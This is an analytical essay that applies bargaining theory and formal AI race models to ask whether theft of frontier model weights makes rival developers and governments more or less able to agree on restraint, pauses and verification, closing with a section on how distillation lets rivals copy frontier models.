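Theft can make a race less rewarding for both sides without bringing them closer to an agreement. They still have to settle who gets what, and each has to believe the other will keep its promises.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries fight when war destroys lives and wealth. Two countries that expect the same result could agree to it beforehand and avoid those losses. Fearon thought that rational leaders could still fail to reach such a deal for three reasons. A country may know something about its own strength that its rival does not, and have a reason to lie about it. It may be unable to make a believable promise about what it will do later, when it is stronger. Or the two countries may want something they can't divide, although Fearon doubted that this explains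 many wars, because the side that gets it can usually compensate the other. The same reasoning applies to an AI race, in which both sides also lose something that an agreement would preserve.

### A worked example

Suppose the winner of a race gets a prize worth 10. The leader wins nine times out of ten, and the added risk from racing lowers each side's expected payoff by 1. The leader can then expect 8 from racing and the follower 0. If they don't race, they can share the full 10, which is 2 more than their combined payoff from racing. Any deal that gives the follower between 0 and 2, and the leader the rest, leaves neither of them worse off.

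Now suppose the follower has a 60 percent chance of stealing the leader's model, and that a theft gives each an equal chance of winning the race. The leader's chance of winning falls to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 66 percent. Its expected payoff is then 5.6 and the follower's is 2.4, which again add up to 8. Theft shifts the terms of a deal in the follower's favour, but a deal still saves only 2.

A closer race might also be more dangerous. If each side's loss from racing doubles to 2, the leader expects 4.6 from racing and the follower 1.4, and a deal avoids a combined loss of 4. This leaves more room for a deal, but only because failing to agree has become worse.

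| | Leader expects from racing | Follower expects from racing | What a deal saves | Follower's share in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Theft succeeds 60 percent of the time | 5.6 | 2.4 | 2 | 2.4 to 4.4 |
| The same, and the closer race costs twice as much | 4.6 | 1.4 | 4 | 1.4 to 5.4 |

As long as both sides agree on the odds, the room for a deal equals their combined cost of racing, whoever is likely to win. The shrinking-prize argument is instead about how much better it is to win than to lose. Theft can greatly reduce that difference without changing the room for a deal. It could even leave less room for a deal. If rivals race less recklessly because winning is worth less, and the cost of racing falls to 0.5 each, a deal saves only 1.

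The last column of the table also shows that if the cost of racing stays at 1, no division of the prize is acceptable both with and without theft. A follower that would have settled for 1 wants at least 2.4 once it has a spy in place. A leader that agreed to give up 3 under the threat of theft will regret it once its models are secure. So a change in security on either side could upset a deal both had accepted.

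Theft can also create the need for a deal. In this example, a follower that can't steal gains nothing from racing, so it has no reason to race and the leader has nobody to bargain with. Gan's illustrative payoffs for an agreement between two countries give a similar result. A country does better by racing than by standing aside only if it expects more than a third of the control over the outcome. With a 10 percent share, a follower would get 0.04 from racing and 0.6 from standing aside. With a 34 percent share, which is its chance of winning after theft in the example above, it would get 0.62 from racing, so it would race. The leader would then have a reason to negotiate, though better security might have prevented the problem.

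### Disagreement about the chance of theft

The example so far assumes that both sides know how likely theft is, but in practice the leader can only guess. Suppose the leader believes its weights are safe and expects 8 from racing, while the follower has a spy inside the leader's company and expects 2.4. Their expectations add up to 10.4, more than the whole prize, so no deal can satisfy both. In this example, talks fail whenever the follower's estimate of the chance of theft is more than 50 percentage points higher than the leader's.

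The follower could prove it has a spy by revealing the spy, but the leader would then get rid of the spy. A follower without a spy has reason to hint that it has one, so the leader should not believe hints. This is an especially hard case of Fearon's problem of private information. A country that wants better terms can show its rival its missiles or data centres and still have them afterwards, but secret access to a rival's computers is useful only while it stays secret.

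The leader may also misjudge which thefts are dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted that operations less ambitious than stealing weights could still eliminate a substantial part of a developer's lead. A company that feels safe because it has secured its weights might therefore overestimate its position and refuse reasonable terms.

A more dangerous race makes this kind of disagreement less of an obstacle. If racing lowers each side's payoff by 2, the two sides can disagree almost completely about the chance of theft and still have something to gain from a deal.

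### Promises that a leader could break later

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said that he would probably favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but raised much the same doubts about enforcing a pause as he had in his essay that month. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), uses the exchange to introduce the problem of coordination between firms.

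The leader may become strong enough to ignore its agreement with the follower. Suppose the follower agrees to stop racing in return for 3 of the 10, which the leader will hand over gradually. A year later, the leader secures its models. The follower can no longer steal anything and expects nothing from racing, so the leader no longer needs to hand over the rest. A follower that sees this coming will want to race, or steal, while it still can. Fearon explained preventive wars in the same way. A country that expects to grow weaker may attack now, because its rival can't credibly promise not to take advantage later.

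*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) points out that if the leader paid the follower everything in advance, the follower could take the payment and carry on racing. Paying by instalments also fails, because the leader will pay only as long as the follower could still catch up. The follower therefore expects the payments to stop and has a reason to break the deal just before they do. The leader expects this and would rather break the deal even earlier. If both can predict when the payments will end, the payments may never start.

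Exposure to theft could make the leader keep its side of the bargain. A leader that can't protect its advances from theft can't pull far ahead, so the follower can always threaten to start racing again. This is probably the best argument from bargaining theory that exposure helps. It does not depend on the prize getting smaller, and it applies whether or not a government wants to dominate.

The leader's vulnerability to theft can support a deal only while it lasts. The leader could promise not to build more powerful models and let inspectors verify this, but it could hardly promise to stay vulnerable, because that would also expose its models to terrorists and every other government. The same vulnerability makes the follower's promise to stop less believable, since the follower could publicly stop development and then resume with a stolen model.

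### Whether a smaller gap makes the race more dangerous

If theft makes a race more dangerous, both sides have more to gain from a deal. Formal models disagree about whether it would.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) imagined several teams, each with a certain capability, that all choose a safety level from 0 to 1 once, at the same time. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

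Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can beat it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Doing so gives the follower about s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). The follower therefore prefers to overtake whenever s is above Δ/e. To stay ahead, the leader can't be any safer than this:

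Δ / e

If e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.6, it can maintain 60 percent safety. If theft cuts its lead to 0.2, it can maintain only 20 percent, and the risk of disaster doubles from 40 to 80 percent. In this model, a smaller gap makes the race much more dangerous and a deal correspondingly more valuable.

However, theft also reduces enmity (e), since losing is less bad for a team that can steal the winner's model. If theft cuts both the lead and enmity to a third of their previous size, the leader is exactly as careful as before. Theft makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity proportionally more than it reduces the lead. The situation is least safe when a follower has already stolen today's model but expects the next one to be better protected, because the gap is small and losing is still terrible.

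Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities. In one example, two teams have e at 1, and each is equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1. Both choose 50 percent safety if they know neither their own capability nor the other's, but the winner's safety averages only 33 percent if they know both. A spy who copies a model also learns how good it is, so theft might make the race more dangerous even if the follower never uses the copy.

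Stafford and Trager doubted that this result applies to AI yet. The result assumes that teams know exactly what they must do to outdo each other and that the team that does slightly more is certain to win, but nobody yet knows exactly what it would take to build an AI that transforms the balance of power.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a different model, in which the main danger is a frustrated follower. Two states compete to use a risky new technology, such as an autonomous weapon. Each has one of three levels of knowledge and some chance of reaching the next level in each round. In every round, a state can wait, use the most capable version it knows how to build, or, once it knows enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. A more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. At the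 highest level of knowledge, the technology is safe and always works. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster, where e is less than 1 because losing is always less bad than a disaster.

In one example, a state that uses the best version it can build runs an 11 percent risk of disaster each time, while a state one level ahead can use the same version with a risk of only 1 percent. Suppose also that each attempt ends the contest half the time, in either a win or a disaster. A follower that tries its best version then wins 39 percent of the time and causes a disaster 11 percent of the time. If it would otherwise certainly lose, the attempt is worthwhile when losing is more than 22 percent as bad as a disaster. If both states keep using this version, the contest ends in disaster about 12 percent of the time if the follower is behind, but only 2 percent of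 the time if it has caught up.

With such a follower, theft would make the race safer, because the follower could compete without gambling on something it barely understands. But Stafford and colleagues found this only when enmity is high and the follower's weaker technology works fairly well. A follower that minds losing less, or is too far behind to have a real chance, tends to hold back, so helping it catch up makes a disaster more likely. They compared this to a footrace, in which runners who are far behind give up and those a little closer are the most tempted to cut corners.

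*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides fairly weak evidence that being behind makes people reckless. The finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the experiment supported neither of its two preregistered hypotheses.

Stafford and colleagues also considered what would happen if great powers could no longer keep secrets from each other. Two hostile states with equal knowledge would take fewer risks than an unequal pair. But some states that had been too weak to compete would now be able to, which could increase the risk dramatically. With more competitors, each state would also have less hope of winning if it waited for a safe version. And a state with a temporary advantage would have a reason to use it quickly, before its secrets leaked.

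That last reaction seems the most worrying for AI. China is months rather than decades behind, and the Chinese and American governments distrust each other, so China could well be a follower that gambles. Theft might make China less likely to gamble, while making the American leader less careful for the reason Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave. The models don't show which effect would be larger, so doubling the cost of racing in the worked example is a guess about what theft does, and the opposite guess would be about as reasonable.

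### Whether a smaller gap makes a pause easier

A pause might also become easier or harder to keep as the gap between rivals changes. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two countries each decide once whether to race or pause. A country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, while a country that pauses and wins does so safely. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but a country that pauses can still win if its rival pauses too, or if it is far enough ahead.

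The table applies the paper's formulas to the case where the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. It gives the harm from losing control as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

| Leader's advantage | Chance that the leader wins if both do the same | Both can stick to a pause if the cost is at least | Both can get stuck in a race if the cost is below |
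|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (level) | 50 percent | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73 percent | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88 percent | 3.6 | 1.4 |

As the gap closes, a pause can hold even if the countries put the cost lower, because the follower has less to gain by overtaking a leader that has stopped. But they can also get stuck in a race even if they put the cost much higher, because neither will pause alone. Suppose both put the cost at 3. With an advantage of 0.2, the leader pauses and the follower keeps racing. If theft makes them level, they may both pause or both race, depending on whether they trust each other. If both put the cost at 5, theft does harm, because a pause was the only stable outcome when the leader was ahead by 0.2, and now a race is stable too.

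In the case in the table, the paper's formulas make a race harder to avoid when one country has a modest lead than when the two are level. Racing is the only stable outcome for level countries if the cost is below 1.6, but with an advantage of about 0.13 it is the only one for any cost up to 3.1. A leader with that advantage is not far enough ahead to pause alone, and its follower still has too much to gain from racing. This doesn't quite match the paper's description of a race as hardest to avoid when the countries are nearly level.

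If theft also reduces the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched countries can keep a pause once the cost reaches 0.8, instead of 1.6, and they can no longer get stuck in a race once it exceeds 5.9, instead of 8.9. So, in this model, theft helps more by making defeat less bad than by closing the gap between the countries. But the countries choose only once, so neither can respond if the other breaks its promise.

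In a model where they can respond, a leader sometimes lets its rival catch up on purpose. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. What counts as a safe level of capability rises steadily as safety research advances. If the more capable firm goes above that level, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Before a disaster, each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. (Their *Racing to Ruin* begins with two level firms, so it can't show what a gap does.)

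When the danger is great enough, the firms can settle into a pattern in which the follower goes at full speed until it catches the leader, which may slow down to wait. The two then advance together only as fast as safety research allows. Fudenberg and Koh do not include theft, but theft would shorten the wait. In one of their examples, the follower gains on a leader that has slowed down at half the follower's full speed, so a theft that halved the gap would also halve the wait.

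Waiting makes sense for the leader only if the follower will slow down once it catches up. If the follower always races, the leader in this example gets 0.3396 by waiting for it and 0.3448 by racing from the start. The difference is small, but it is enough for the leader to refuse to wait. If safety research is too far behind, the leader keeps racing whatever the follower would do, because waiting for the research would sacrifice too much growth and leave both firms in danger for too long. In that case, even if theft brought the follower level with the leader, that alone would not persuade either firm to slow down.

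### Trading technology for restraint

A leader could offer the follower technology in a bargain. Stafford and Trager named their paper *The IAEA Solution* after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power while checking that they don't build weapons. In their model, two countries can fund research in each round. Research sometimes produces a useful discovery, and sometimes an accident that hurts both countries. Any discovery may be the one that leads to transformative AI. The country that gets there first benefits in every later round, and the other is harmed in every later round.

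The leader can offer to share an older discovery each time it makes a new one, if the follower agrees to do no research. This keeps the gap between them constant. If either breaks the deal, they race from then on. The follower gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research, the leader can be sure of arriving first, and accidents are rarer because only one country is experimenting.

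If ordinary discoveries are not very valuable, a follower that is far enough behind will accept the deal or drop out without one. When they are more valuable, the follower will race unless the leader shares, however far behind it is. Whether the leader shares then depends on the gap. In one example, the deal works only when the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. If the follower is one behind, it would rather try to win. If it is three or more behind, the leader feels safe enough to keep everything for itself. So a theft that reduced the gap from three discoveries to two would make a deal possible, and another that reduced it to one would make a deal impossible again.

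Lowering the stakes can also prevent a deal. In the same example, losing the race leaves a country worse off by 4 per round. If that loss is only 1, no deal is possible at any gap. The follower would accept one, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything. This suggests that a leader may need to fear losing before it will offer anything, which counts against the hope that theft will bring rivals to negotiate by making defeat less serious.

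Theft also reduces what the leader's offer is worth to the follower. In this example, each shared discovery gives the follower 0.45 per round forever, which is worth 9 today. A follower with a 60 percent chance of stealing that discovery could expect 5.4 without the deal, so the offer adds only 3.6. If theft always succeeds, the offer adds nothing and a threat to stop sharing has no force, so the follower makes the same choice about whether to race with or without the deal.

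The leader also gives up less by sharing something it would probably have lost anyway, so it might offer more by sharing several discoveries at a time. But that would narrow the gap, and a follower that gets too close would rather try to win. Stafford and Trager argued that limiting the spread of dangerous technology has an indirect benefit, because it "preserves the value of sharing those technologies" in return for good behaviour. This is the strongest support in these models for the view that a secure lead makes a deal possible, since the leader needs to have something that the follower wants and can't simply take.

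Some kinds of help are hard to steal. Stafford and Trager count training another country's scientists and advising them on how to operate a technology safely as forms of sharing. A follower that gets tested designs with proper instructions can avoid repeating the leader's accidents, while one that steals a model may have to find its faults on its own. A deal could therefore offer this help even to a follower that already has the weights.

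But safety advice can also increase the overall danger. In one example in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where enmity is fairly low, both states hold back their most powerful technology if the risk of disaster from using it is above about 20 percent. If the risk falls below about 17 percent, both use the best version they have at every stage, and the overall danger rises. Stafford and colleagues found that safety advice is more likely to help when enmity is high, because hostile states may use the technology despite the risk. However, an American government that distrusted China would probably be least willing to share its safety research when enmity is high.

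The leader could also pay the follower in money. In Stafford and Trager's model, such payments can work, sometimes even where sharing technology would not. But they are prone to the unravelling described earlier, because a paid follower stops advancing while the leader moves on. Sharing technology avoids this by keeping the gap constant, and theft could do the same. A follower that kept stealing would stay close enough to race, so the leader would have to keep paying. Exposure to theft might therefore save a deal based on money, although it ruins one based on technology. The deal based on money would work only as long as the follower kept stealing from the leader.

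The leader could offer chips, which may appeal to the follower because it can't copy them and China is short of them. But chips would also make the follower stronger if it ever decided to race again, especially if it had a stolen model to run on them. Fearon saw a similar problem with land that has military value, where a country that gives some up to avoid a war may be in a weaker position when its rival asks for more. Access to markets would strengthen the follower less, but the leader could withdraw it as soon as it felt secure.

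## Whether seeing a rival's progress calms a race

Stealing a rival's model might also calm a race by revealing the rival's actual progress, if developers race partly because each fears that the other is further ahead than it really is.

### Assuming the worst

The LessWrong commenter who doubted that anyone could keep weights from state hackers argued that a government that suspects its rival has a decisive model will race harder if it can't look inside the rival's lab to check. The commenter guessed that it would be best if the major powers could all access each other's models, and thought that being able to check would help more than the shrinking prize would.

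Suppose two rivals are level, but each sees a 30 percent chance that the other is far ahead. If being far behind would be disastrous, that chance is enough to make both speed up. Each then sees the other speeding up and speeds up further. If they could check each other's progress, as countries can count each other's nuclear warheads, both could settle at a slower pace.

The fear may be justified, though. If both estimates are well judged, one rival is far behind in 60 percent of such cases, and they are level in the other 40 percent. Seeing inside each other's labs would reassure both rivals when they are level. In the other cases it would confirm one side's fears, so whether it calms the race depends largely on what a rival does when it learns that it is behind.

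Another participant thought warheads were a poor analogy for models. A country can count its rival's warheads without acquiring them, but stealing a model gives it the model itself, although a thief with fewer chips gets less out of it. Warheads also barely help a country build more warheads, whereas a model that can do AI research speeds up work on the next model. A country with several thousand warheads gains almost nothing from more, so it loses little by stopping, but a country that leaves its rival's model unused may soon be far behind.

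This participant also suspected that companies underestimate how close their rivals are to superintelligence. If so, seeing their rivals' progress would alarm them. The first commenter replied that governments might underreact now and overreact later, as they did with COVID-19.

Someone then asked whether rivals could get the same information without taking the model, by letting each other question their best models while keeping the weights secure. The first commenter agreed that this would bring much of the same benefit if each developer could prove that the model it showed was its strongest and hadn't been weakened to deceive the rival. That is hard to prove without revealing more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that some checks would similarly miss large AI deployments that a state never makes public, including unsafe research. Stealing a model doesn't solve the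 problem either, since the developer may have a better one on another server.

In a separate discussion, a commenter distinguished between hiding what a project has achieved and hiding how it works. If rivals announced their achievements but protected their methods, they could know the size of the gap between them without spying. Spying might make things worse, because it could narrow the gap and anger a government that found a spy it did not expect. Someone asked how to ensure the announcements were honest, but nobody answered.

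### What rivals do once they know the gap

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, examined what knowledge does to a race. They took the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, applied it to two states and added luck. A state whose score (its capability minus its safety level) is ahead by d wins with this probability:

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

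Here m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, luck alone determines the winner. If m is 6, a state ahead by 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time, and if m is very large, the state ahead is almost certain to win. As before, the winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster, and e is enmity.

If two states are level and know it, each cuts its safety until the extra chance of winning is no longer worth the extra danger. Both end up at this level, or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1:

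2 / (m × e)

With m at 6 and e at 0.9, safety is 37 percent, so the risk of disaster is 63 percent. If one state is ahead by 0.8 and both know it, the model gives 86 percent safety for the leader and 29 percent for the follower. The leader wins four times out of five, and the risk of disaster falls to 25 percent.

In this model, states cut corners when a small sacrifice of safety could decide the race, and that temptation is greatest when they are level. Learning that they are level is therefore dangerous, although the same news was reassuring in the 30 percent example, which is about fear of being behind.

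In an unequal race, only the leader is more careful than it would be in a level one. The follower is more reckless, which is consistent with *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, but it seldom wins. This pattern is reassuring only if the loser's work is harmless. Emery-Xu and colleagues found the race more dangerous when the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. AI seems likely to meet that condition, because both sides train and run powerful models long before anyone wins.

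They compared three cases: neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or each knows both. The table applies their formulas to a race in which the better performer always wins, with enmity at 0.9. Each state is equally likely to have any capability from 0 to the maximum shown.

| Maximum capability | Risk if neither knows anything | Risk if each knows only its own capability | Risk if each knows both |
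|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

Ignorance is safest because a state that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would help. If states know only their own capability, the danger comes from races between two weak states, since each knows it has to gamble, but if they also know their rival's, it comes from close races. As the range of capabilities widens, races between two weak states become rare faster than close races do, so openness looks worse further down the table.

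When luck matters more, openness becomes the safer option, because cutting corners no longer decides a close race. In one example with the same enmity and a maximum capability of 1.44, openness is safer when m is below 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expected decisiveness to be low early in a race, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. AI developers now seem fairly sure that more computing power and better methods will give them better models, even if they don't know exactly what superintelligence requires. A leak that would have calmed the race a few years ago might therefore intensify it now or later.

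Unlike an inspection, theft closes the gap as well as revealing it. In the worked example, an inspection that reveals a gap of 0.8 leaves the risk at 25 percent, while a theft that makes the two sides level raises it to 63 percent. Theft also makes losing less bad, but it would have to halve enmity, to about 0.45, to bring the risk back down to 26 percent.

Theft also gives information only to the thief, whereas in the three cases both states get the same kind of information. A leader that suspects a theft knows less about its follower than it did before, because it can't tell what the follower now has.

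### Being seen to stop

A developer may care more about whether its rival is still advancing than about exactly how capable the rival is. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop for good. Each advance risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk disappears once both have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. Beyond a certain level of technology, a firm would rather stop than go on, even if its rival stood still. Once both reach that level, either can stop knowing that the other will follow at once, so neither goes further.

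Stopping first is expensive if the rival is slow to find out. Until it does, the rival keeps improving and taking profits from the firm that stopped, and the danger of disaster continues. The table uses one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with a year as the unit of time, so racing carries a 63 percent chance of disaster each year. Its figures are in years' worth of current profits.

| What happens | Value if news takes two years on average | Value if news takes one month on average |
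|---|---|---|
| Both stop at once | 10 | 10 |
| The firm stops second | 5.5 | 9.6 |
| The firm stops first | 3.2 | 9.1 |
| Neither ever stops | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The firm stops and its rival never does | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Each firm would rather stop second than first, but stopping first is still much better than racing forever. In this example, two firms that are each sure the other will act sensibly can get stuck in an endless race only if the news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average.

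The bigger obstacle is doubt about whether the rival would ever stop. If the news takes two years to arrive, stopping first is worthwhile if a firm sees at least a 17 percent chance that its rival will follow. If it takes a month, a 5 percent chance is enough. These thresholds are so low because racing is so deadly in the example.

Better information can also do harm. The two firms might agree to stop on the same day instead of one going first. Each is then tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped, and the faster news arrives, the less it loses by waiting. Suppose each sees about an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 28 months, an agreed date can work. If it takes less than about seven months, having one firm stop first can work. For delays in between, neither method works and the firms race until disaster strikes.

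In issue 468 of *Import AI*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark took the paper as support for "trust, but verify" and called for companies to share information about their progress and for tools to check it. The paper supports this approach if the tools are good. But rivals who barely trust each other might do worse with mediocre verification than with very little.

Spies could tell a developer that its rival has stopped racing. But a developer stops first because it expects its rival to notice, so spies help only if that developer suspects it is being spied on. A developer that believes it is secure has no reason to expect anyone to see it stop, while one that assumes its rivals have thoroughly penetrated it can expect them to notice within weeks. If only one developer has spies, it can see its rival stop, but the rival can't see whether the developer has followed.

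### Pausing until safety research catches up

Developers can start again after a pause, and Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows for this. In the paper, a leader sometimes waits for its follower. Disaster threatens only when capability exceeds a safe level, and safety research raises that level.

In the racing equilibrium, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader waits and the two firms then advance at the speed of safety research. The leader may first race to a chosen distance above the safe level, then pause until the safe level or its rival catches up. Firms that are tied slightly above the safe level also pause, but if they are too far above it, they race.

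Which of these can last depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the yearly rate at which a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress at full speed lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as a single yearly rate of disaster, the constant rate that would make racing exactly as unattractive as it really is. There are three regions:

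- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. Even two firms that trusted each other completely would earn more by racing together.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The firms would prefer to pace together, but a firm whose rival always races does better by racing too.
- Above (1 − g)α, only pacing is an equilibrium. Racing is so dangerous that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival won't.

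Suppose α is 100 percent a year, β is 90 percent, and safety research advances at half speed. The cutoffs are then 5 and 50 percent a year. If safety research advanced at 90 percent of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 1 and 10 percent, because a firm that paced itself would give up much less growth.

In the wide middle region, a firm can deter its rival from cheating by threatening to race forever at any sign of it. But AI developers often use a model internally before they release it, so their rivals may not see their progress for months. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag before a new model becomes visible, earns money and adds to the danger. A firm that cheats can race unseen for the whole lag. If the lag is a year and safety research advances at half speed, the cheating firm is half a year of full-speed work ahead by the time its rival responds, and it keeps that lead.

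The table applies their formulas to the same example, assuming that the firms value next year's profits about 20 percent less than this year's and that the rate of disaster is the same everywhere above the safe level.

| Yearly rate of disaster while racing | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 7% | About 3 months |
| 10% | About 8 months |
| 20% | About 23 months |
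| 50% or more | Any |

The model doesn't include theft or spying, but it seems to follow that spies would help by shortening the lag. If the rate of disaster is 10 percent and developers keep new AI models to themselves for a year, pacing fails. A spy who reports on internal AI models within six months could make pacing work. A spy who also steals them would remove the cheat's lead, which is the reason for cheating.

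However, the firms in the model never misread what they see. A real spy might mistake a large experiment for a secret training run, or believe a planted document. If each side responds to any sign of cheating by racing forever, one false report could end a pause that both sides were keeping. A milder response would let the pause survive more mistakes, but would also deter cheating less.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators follow their internal work, which is also the first step in Amodei's September plan. An evaluator can report how capable a model is without giving rivals the model, and the developers know that the evaluator is there. American companies could probably agree on an evaluator, but the American and Chinese governments would have more trouble finding one that both trusted.

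### When inspectors see too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors who see enough to verify an agreement often see enough to threaten the country they are inspecting. The inspected country has to be open enough for its rival to catch cheating. But if the rival would learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement, the inspected country will refuse inspections. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

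In their model, a country that cheats has some chance in each period of completing its new weapon. It loses the benefits of the agreement if its rival catches it, or once its success becomes obvious. Suppose those benefits are worth 2, a successful breakout is worth 10, and each attempt costs 0.2. To deter cheating, the rival needs about a 33 percent chance of catching the cheater if attempts succeed 10 percent of the time, and almost 88 percent if they succeed 20 percent of the time.

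Theft makes close monitoring more necessary, because a stolen model can speed up a breakout. But spies also make monitoring easier, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

If spies and satellites are enough to catch cheating, nobody has to let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman think this is why the naval treaties between the world wars limited large warships. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so the great powers could rely on espionage and newspapers. Those sources were not enough for aircraft, because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. An agreement on aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain objected partly because inspectors would have seen how far its stocks of war material had run down.

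Iraq's resistance to weapons inspections before the 2003 war is a more extreme case. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had concealed his weapons programmes, but that office also handled his personal security, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. By then Iraq no longer had the weapons, but it could not prove this without helping his enemies.

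Under the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to ban their intermediate-range missiles, a sensor at one factory could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* looks for similar ways for a state to show that it follows rules on AI models, data and code without exposing its secrets or those of its companies.

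Like battleships, large data centres take a long time to build and are hard to hide, so spies and satellites might be enough to verify a limit on how many a country builds. Their use is more like aircraft production, since the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model. Checking how the chips are used would bring inspectors close to secret training methods.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that channels for reporting AI incidents can build trust while revealing little sensitive information. The United States and China agreed on such a channel in September, but it would not reveal a secret training run.

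### Whether leaky developers are easier to inspect

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less threatening where there are few other secrets near the thing inspected, or where outsiders already know most of them. A developer whose methods have leaked should therefore have less to fear from inspectors than one whose methods are still secret. If so, exposure to theft would help rivals reach an agreement for a reason unrelated to the size of the prize. A developer that publishes its models' weights would have even less to fear. The AI Futures Project's plan to make almost all research public would deliberately create this situation without theft.

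An AI developer with poor security may still want to hide how poor it is. Britain feared inspectors because they would have discovered its weakness. Inspectors at such a developer would see where its security is weak, and a government could use that knowledge to steal the next model or sabotage a data centre. The developer's secrets may also have leaked to one country but not to the others that would send inspectors, so it would still have those secrets to protect.

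China may have more to fear from inspections than its companies' published models suggest. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a state that controls its press and hides much about its economy and politics, especially if its military runs the inspected sites. An inspector sent to look at chips there might also learn a good deal about other things the state keeps hidden.

Inspections also prove less when a developer's security is weak. To verify an agreement, inspectors may need to know where every copy of a model is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a developer could show this by keeping the weights secure enough that they never leave a particular data centre, and letting other countries verify the security. A developer whose weights are easy to steal can't give that assurance, even if it is completely honest about its own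 copies.

Strict security could make inspectors less of a threat. If a physical limit keeps the weights inside a building, an inspector can't carry them out, so a developer with good security can give access to people whom a careless developer would have to keep away from its models. An inspector could still remember a training method, so existing leaks lower the added risk of inspection mainly for methods. For weights, the well-secured developer is probably easier to inspect.

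## How quickly frontier models are copied, and what the copier gains

A leading developer gains less from being first if its rivals soon match its model. Most of the public evidence about copying comes from distillation, because developers can count the queries copiers send to their models, and anyone can test the models copiers release.

### How distillation works

Distillation starts with prompts, the questions and tasks that a developer wants its own model to handle well. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert put the usual number at about a million and thought that getting good ones was often the hardest part. The developer gives the prompts to a stronger teacher model and saves the answers, with the reasoning behind them if possible. It then trains the student model to predict each answer one token at a time, changing the student's weights to make the teacher's next token more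 likely. After enough examples, the student handles new problems much as the teacher would. It may also pick up the teacher's other habits. DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and reproduced GPT-4's jokes, according to Arbel and Tokson.

"Distillation" originally meant only training a student model to match the probability that a teacher model gives to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal all these probabilities, so a rival has to train on the text the model produces. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, calls such text synthetic data and describes it as arguably the most useful everyday tool for improving models.

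Copying saves computing power because the teacher's developer has already done much of the trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed, and most of the computing power goes into producing the attempts. A student trained on finished solutions doesn't have to generate the failed ones. The copier also avoids some of the experiments that led to the teacher, and much of the cost of hiring mathematicians, doctors and other experts to write out their reasoning.

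Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says about four billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. It suggests, on evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can make a developer's compute several times as effective, but probably not ten times. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation tripled the effectiveness of their compute, the two together would still have the equivalent of less than a third of Anthropic's.

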